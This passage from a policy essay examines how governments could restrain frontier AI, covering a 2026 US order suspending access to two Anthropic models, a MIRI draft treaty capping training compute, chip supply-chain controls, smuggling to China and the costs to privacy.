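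The power to withdraw a model is a stronger threat than a fine. If a fifth of the developer's revenue came from the EU and it lost all of that when the Commission withdrew its models, it would lose $20 million a day, or more than the maximum fine after 55 days. The loss would continue until the developer complied, much as a tanker owner lost money every day that a port detained his ship. Customers who moved to a rival in the meantime might never return.

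Withdrawing a model also hurts its users, so the Commission may be reluctant to order it. The threat is more credible when other developers offer similar models, because users lose little by switching, while the developer of the withdrawn model loses its customers. Withdrawing every developer's models at once would be much harder, because users would have no comparable alternative.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

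On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was on general sale with safeguards, while Mythos 5 lacked some of them and went to a smaller group of customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

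Officials were concerned that users might be able to bypass the safeguards limiting Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software weaknesses. Anthropic said the problem was narrow and that it had not received detailed written support for the government's position.

The order covered foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. Sorting users by nationality would probably have been difficult, especially where other companies had built the models into their own products. The order therefore disrupted far more users than it required, because American customers lost access too.

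About two weeks later, the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again. The department withdrew the whole order on 30 June, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to:

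- look for security risks and address them
- cooperate with the government on protocols for these models and future ones
- report malicious activity to the government.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the department could restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with new classifiers, programs that screen requests, to block more cybersecurity tasks. For a while, some ordinary coding requests went to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic also promised to give the government access to future models before release. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* says it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Safety and reporting duties thus replaced a ban on access for some users. Anthropic had a strong reason to accept these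 duties while it was earning nothing from its best models.

There is little evidence of what customers used during the 18 days. Opus 4.8 remained available, so they had at least one legal alternative from the same company. Greenberg Traurig advised its clients to find every tool that relied on the suspended models, consider rerouting it and keep a record of the replacement. If they did, their records could show how much work moved to Opus 4.8, how much moved to a rival and how much stopped. Without such figures, the episode shows that a substitute was available but not how good it was.

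The order worked quickly because the models ran on central servers and customers had no copies, so one company could cut off everyone. That company could hardly have hidden a refusal, and a wilful breach of American export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison. An authority that faces a few such companies can stop access to a model in a day, faster than in any of the earlier enforcement examples. It could not do this with an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies.

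Stopping access for 18 days is also very different from restraining development for years. Anthropic could keep training new models, and its customers could reasonably expect the suspension to end soon. A longer suspension would have given them more reason to move to suppliers outside American control. Some European lawmakers were already calling the American power a "kill switch" and arguing that Europe needed its own AI. The same month, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not "optimal".

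The order was quick partly because the government had to explain so little. If Anthropic's account is right, the company lost access to its best models without seeing detailed reasons and reached an agreement before any court had reviewed the order. A permanent restriction would be much more likely to be challenged in court, as the encryption controls were in the 1990s, and the government would then have to show evidence that it may not have needed in June.

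## Can control of chips replace a missing substitute?

The order against Fable 5 cut people off from a finished model for 18 days. To keep developers from building better models for years, a government would have to control something they need to build them. Ideas and data are easy to copy, and researchers can move abroad. Specialised chips are scarce, expensive and very hard to make, so most proposals for a lasting limit start with them. If governments controlled the chips, developers might have to obey a cap even though they had no substitute for a larger model.

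### From lithography to data centres

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes the chip supply chain. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research group that wants to prevent anyone from building AI much smarter than humans until doing so is safe.

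| Stage | How concentrated it is |
|---|---|
| Lithography machines, which print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light | One maker, ASML |
| Chip design | Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips |
| Fabrication of the processor | TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, and probably only two or three plants make most AI chips |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | Two or three companies dominate |
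| Data centres | Relatively few large sites hold most of the computing power |

The concentrated AI chip industry looks much like the tanker industry, where an authority could watch a few shipyards and ports. Chips may be even easier to control in one respect, because they are useful for only a few years, so a hidden stock loses its value unless someone keeps replenishing it. The main exception to the concentration is China's own chip industry, which is still small but growing.

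Training a frontier model is much easier to monitor than running one. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few can run the finished model. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with more than 100,000 chips are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use, and that intelligence agencies can probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Chips training a model also have to exchange far more data than chips running one, so inspectors could prevent training but still allow use by connecting the chips with slow cables.

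A finished model is also hard to get rid of. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and developers make many copies during training. Nobody has a reliable way to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone.

### The MIRI treaty

The treaty would start with the United States and China, each with a veto, with the goal of adding every other country. Its limits would depend on how many computing operations a developer uses to train a model.

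| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

The treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the level at which California's SB 53 requires safety plans from developers. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would prohibit developers from repeating work they have already done. People could keep using existing models as the permitted substitute, but developers could modify them with at most 10²³ operations of further training.

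Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (Nvidia chips from 2022, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep it in a registered and monitored site. Governments would have 120 days to move such clusters and list every chip in them. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small unregistered cluster could not practically break the ban.

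Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a registered site, and factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making chips. Members could not normally sell chips to countries outside the treaty. Like the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, this restriction would give countries a reason to join but would put little pressure on a country that can make its own supply.

The treaty would also restrict research on more efficient training, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Officials would interview researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but consider it necessary because better methods would otherwise make the cap ineffective.

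They admit that there is no political will for such a treaty, and that it would mean giving up useful technology and the American lead.

### What exists and what does not

MIRI researchers rated each measure's readiness in a separate paper, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025). The table gives some of their ratings.

| Readiness in mid-2025 | Measures |
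|---|---|
| No technical obstacle | Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres, verifying that a chip plant has shut down, keeping track of researchers |
| Needs significant work | Moving chips to declared sites, inspecting chip plants, defining which research to ban |
| No working prototype | Secure chips that report their location or enforce limits on their own use, monitoring of consumer computers |

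The first row mostly requires people and paperwork, which is encouraging. In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built software that could show which country a chip is in (Reuters, *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, 2026). The software is optional, so it falls far short of a device that a hostile government could not disable. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips able to resist tampering by a state that feared being caught are two to five years away. Until then, inspectors would have to work on site, or owners would have to switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify. Switching them off would also take away the existing models that make the treaty tolerable.

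### How fast a fixed threshold erodes

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. If the amount needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is

1 / log₁₀(*g*) years

Published estimates of *g* run from 3 to 60. At 3, a tenfold fall takes about 2.1 years, and at 60 it takes about 7 months. The table also shows how this would affect the treaty's limits if research continued at the same pace.

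| Fall in computation needed | Time to fall tenfold | Until a model that needs 10²⁴ operations needs only 10²² | Until a job for 100,000 chips fits on 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 8 years |
| 10-fold a year | 1 year | 2 years | 3.8 years |
| 60-fold a year | 7 months | 1.1 years | 2.1 years |

An authority can lower the threshold as methods improve, but it then has to find and monitor many more, smaller clusters. If methods improve at the slow rate, governments might have most of a decade before frontier training fits on a cluster too small to register, but at the fast rate they would barely have time to negotiate and ratify a treaty.

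The estimates differ twentyfold, perhaps partly because researchers define "the same capability" differently. Suppose that in one year new methods cut the computation needed to predict text by a factor of three, and better training data cuts the computation needed to answer exam questions by a further factor of five. Researchers would then find a threefold fall if they measured text prediction and a fifteenfold fall if they measured exam scores.

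The estimated rate of progress also depends on the period studied, because progress is uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress in a single step. Estimates will be higher for periods that include such a step. Leading developers also keep their methods and training figures secret, so outsiders must guess some of the numbers.

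Distillation may make the fastest estimates misleading for a treaty. A small model trained on the answers of a large one seems to need very little compute if the compute used to train the large one isn't counted. Under a cap there would be no new large models to learn from, so part of this saving would run out. A cap would also make it harder to test new methods at scale, though it would give researchers more reason to look for efficient ones. The rate under a treaty might therefore be well below 60-fold, but no one has measured it.

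### How governments could lose the option

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026), who co-wrote the treaty, lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so, and judges how hard each would be to reverse. (He is not the Barnett who co-wrote the Mechanize essay.)

| How hard to reverse | Examples |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient training methods, a dangerous model that someone has already trained or released |
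| Difficult | Chips spread too widely to track, new chip factories, an economy that depends on AI |
| Reversible | Lobbying by AI companies, states that refuse inspections, weak penalties |

Some of these dangers make others worse. For example, untracked chips matter more as training becomes more efficient, because a small hidden cluster can then do more. Governments might also add to these dangers by stockpiling chips before an expected ban or by refusing to let inspectors into military data centres.

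Peter Barnett wants governments to track chips now, keep chip production concentrated, require developers to report what their models can do, and start talks between the United States and China. Most of these measures are among the cheaper rules. Suppose a chip registry costs $1 billion a year for ten years, or $10 billion in total, and there is a 5% chance that governments will want to halt AI development and be able to do so only because of the registry. The registry is worth its cost if the ability to halt would then be worth more than $200 billion.

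His argument's weakness is that it gives no date. He says that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and that governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. That is a fair reason to start cheap measures early, but it was an equally good reason several years ago, and it can't show whether the option is still open.

### The export controls

The American effort to keep advanced chips from China is the closest thing to a real test of chip controls. It is meant to preserve the American lead and keep the chips from China's military, so it restricts a rival rather than AI itself. The rules have changed almost every year.

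| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Broad restrictions on advanced chips for China |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits, aimed at chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the first ones |
| January 2025 | A worldwide licence rule, which the next administration declined to enforce |
| April 2025 | Licences required for the H20, a weaker chip made for China, until July |
| December 2025 | President Trump allows sales of the stronger H200, with a 25% fee to the government |
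| November 2026 | Licences for five more countries, and for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies |

Like Chicago's thick plastic bags, Nvidia's weaker chips were legal products that fell just outside the rule. They also sold well. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, China legally received about one million Nvidia chips in 2024, while Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, reportedly made 200,000 of its own.

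Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the best estimate of smuggling, a total of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's. Publicly alleged cases alone add up to almost 300,000, though courts have not yet tested most of the allegations. The main uncertainty is how much smuggling has gone undetected. CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone. Trade records also suggest smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

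According to Epoch AI, smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the original price. Chinese companies that needed them therefore faced a much smaller price increase than methamphetamine buyers did in 1995, when prices tripled.

American prosecutors have brought about six smuggling cases, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* (2026). In one, a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling chips worth at least $160 million, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025). In the largest, prosecutors charged three people connected to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, over a scheme worth about $2.5 billion. In October 2026 they charged another man over servers worth more than $300 million. He had not yet entered a plea, according to Infobae's *Un tercio de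 la IA de China funcionaría con chips* (2026).

Companies often left local salespeople to inspect buyers, though the salespeople stood to gain from the sale. The results were similar in Gujarat, where polluters chose and paid their own auditors.

The US government has since approved more chips for China than smugglers are thought to have delivered. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department licensed 879,000 chips for Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million requested, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Each has at least roughly the computing power of an H100. Few had arrived by July, but Nvidia later reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in one quarter, before it stopped shipping there in November. A chokepoint restricts supply only as much as the government controlling it chooses, and the US government changed its policy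 within months.

Chinese companies could also rent the chips legally abroad. They lease about 65% of data centre capacity in Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). The November rule is the first to address this. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. It is too early to tell whether the rule works.

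### Did the controls slow Chinese developers?

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, argued in December 2025 that the controls were working. He attributed Huawei's recent progress to a chip it had obtained illegally through suppliers in Taiwan and South Korea (Reuters, *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*). He expected its next chip to be worse because Huawei would have to rely on Chinese factories.

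The White House took the opposite view, that selling chips to China gives Huawei less reason to catch up. On this view, which applies the theory of induced innovation to a rival, a restriction leads the rival to develop a substitute that the rule can't reach. Stewart Baker, a former security official, called the hope of keeping China dependent "a delusion" in Free Malaysia Today's *Trump's green light for Nvidia chip sales to China* (2025). He expects China to build its own industry whatever the US sells it. If he is right, relaxing the controls gives up their benefit without slowing Huawei.

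Estimates of how many AI chips China can make vary widely. SemiAnalysis calculates in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that China's leading chipmaker could produce tens of millions of Huawei's AI processors a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. But the processors also need high-bandwidth memory, and actual output has been far lower. Analysts quoted in HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls* think Chinese developers still train on Nvidia chips and would need more time and engineering to switch to Chinese ones.

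Epoch AI's figures imply that China had under a tenth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. That suggests the controls reduced China's supply, but by how much depends on what it would have bought without them. China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories. If it would have had 6 million without the controls, they kept out 4.8 million and smuggling restored about 14% of that. If it would have had only 3 million, smuggling restored about 37% of the loss.

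Fewer chips do not necessarily mean much worse models. The best Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months, and the controls may have lengthened that lag or merely made it more expensive to keep up.

### Would a treaty do better?

Supporters of a treaty can point out that the Chinese government opposes the export controls. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so smugglers face legal risk only until the chips arrive. Under a treaty, Chinese police would also be looking for hidden chips. Such a treaty would have some precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of each other's missiles despite deep distrust.

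A treaty banning all training above 10²⁴ operations can tolerate far less leakage than the export controls, which may be worth having even if a third of China's computing power is smuggled. A tiny fraction of those smuggled chips could be enough to make the ban fail. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 1,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days, and 1,000 is less than 0.2% of the number that smugglers have probably delivered. If dangerous models need 10²⁶ operations, the same cluster would take more than three years, and a violator who wanted to finish sooner would need a site large enough to detect. So the treaty's prospects depend heavily on how much computation a dangerous model requires, which nobody knows.

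Muhammad Amir, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* (2026), doubts that rivals would ever reach the stage of inspections. He argues that each would have to slow down while suspecting that the other had not, and that "you cannot inspect a model the way you inspect a reactor." MIRI proposes inspecting the chips instead. That would work well for large training runs, but poorly once a dangerous model exists or training needs only a few chips. It also would not remove the incentive to cheat. The more valuable advanced AI looks, the more a government stands to gain from a secret project, and the larger the threatened punishment has to be to deter it.

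A government could also leave the treaty. Finke (2026) surveyed earlier treaties for *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* and found none that set conditions for ending the whole agreement because it had achieved its purpose. He recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would decide the conditions for resuming development, and four months' notice from any country that withdraws early. That is about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. But the MIRI treaty would leave existing data centres standing, so a country that left could start training much sooner. Scher and colleagues accept that risk because destroying the chips would also destroy the benefits of today's AI.

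### The cost to privacy and liberty

The treaty would initially change little for ordinary people, because very few individuals own 16 H100s. AI researchers would lose much more. Thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills targeted by the treaty's research restrictions. Governments would monitor their employment, foreign officials could interview them, and teaching or publishing forbidden methods would be an offence. Developers would have to show inspectors the code and data for medium-sized training runs, and that data can include medical records and trade secrets. The treaty limits copying and requires a record of who looked at what, but inspectors from a rival power would still see the material.

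Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse these powers, but reply that superintelligence would be worse for liberty because it could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. That comparison will persuade only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Others will see permanent surveillance set up against a danger that may never arrive. American courts might also object, since a federal court treated source code as protected speech during the dispute over encryption.

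The intrusion would also grow over time. If the computation needed for a dangerous model kept falling, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers or give up the limit. Scher and colleagues consider such monitoring morally undesirable and possibly infeasible, which is much of their case for restricting research instead.

### How to test whether a limit could hold

The rate of erosion is the most important unknown, and researchers could measure it better. They could train models of several sizes with the methods of 2022, 2024 and 2026, compare them on private tests of useful work, and then repeat the exercise without any data produced by larger models. The repeat would be a better guide to progress under a cap. If it showed progress of nearly 3-fold a year, a treaty could remain effective for many years. If it showed nearly 60-fold, control of chips could not hold for long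 without severe limits on research.

Governments could test detection without waiting for a treaty. One agency could hide clusters of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 chips within its own country, and another could try to find them with the powers inspectors would have. Engineers from a rival laboratory could try to defeat the monitoring devices. A treaty would look much more practical if the searchers found nearly every 1,000-chip cluster within a few months.

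The most useful evidence on the export controls would be Chinese developers' records of which training runs they delayed, shrank or cancelled for lack of chips. The November 2026 rule allows a rougher test, because some Chinese companies depend heavily on rented foreign data centres while others own most of their chips. If enforcement is serious and the renters fall behind the owners over the next year or two, the shortage of chips is holding developers back. If both groups keep pace with American companies, either they are still getting the chips or they need fewer than the US government assumed.
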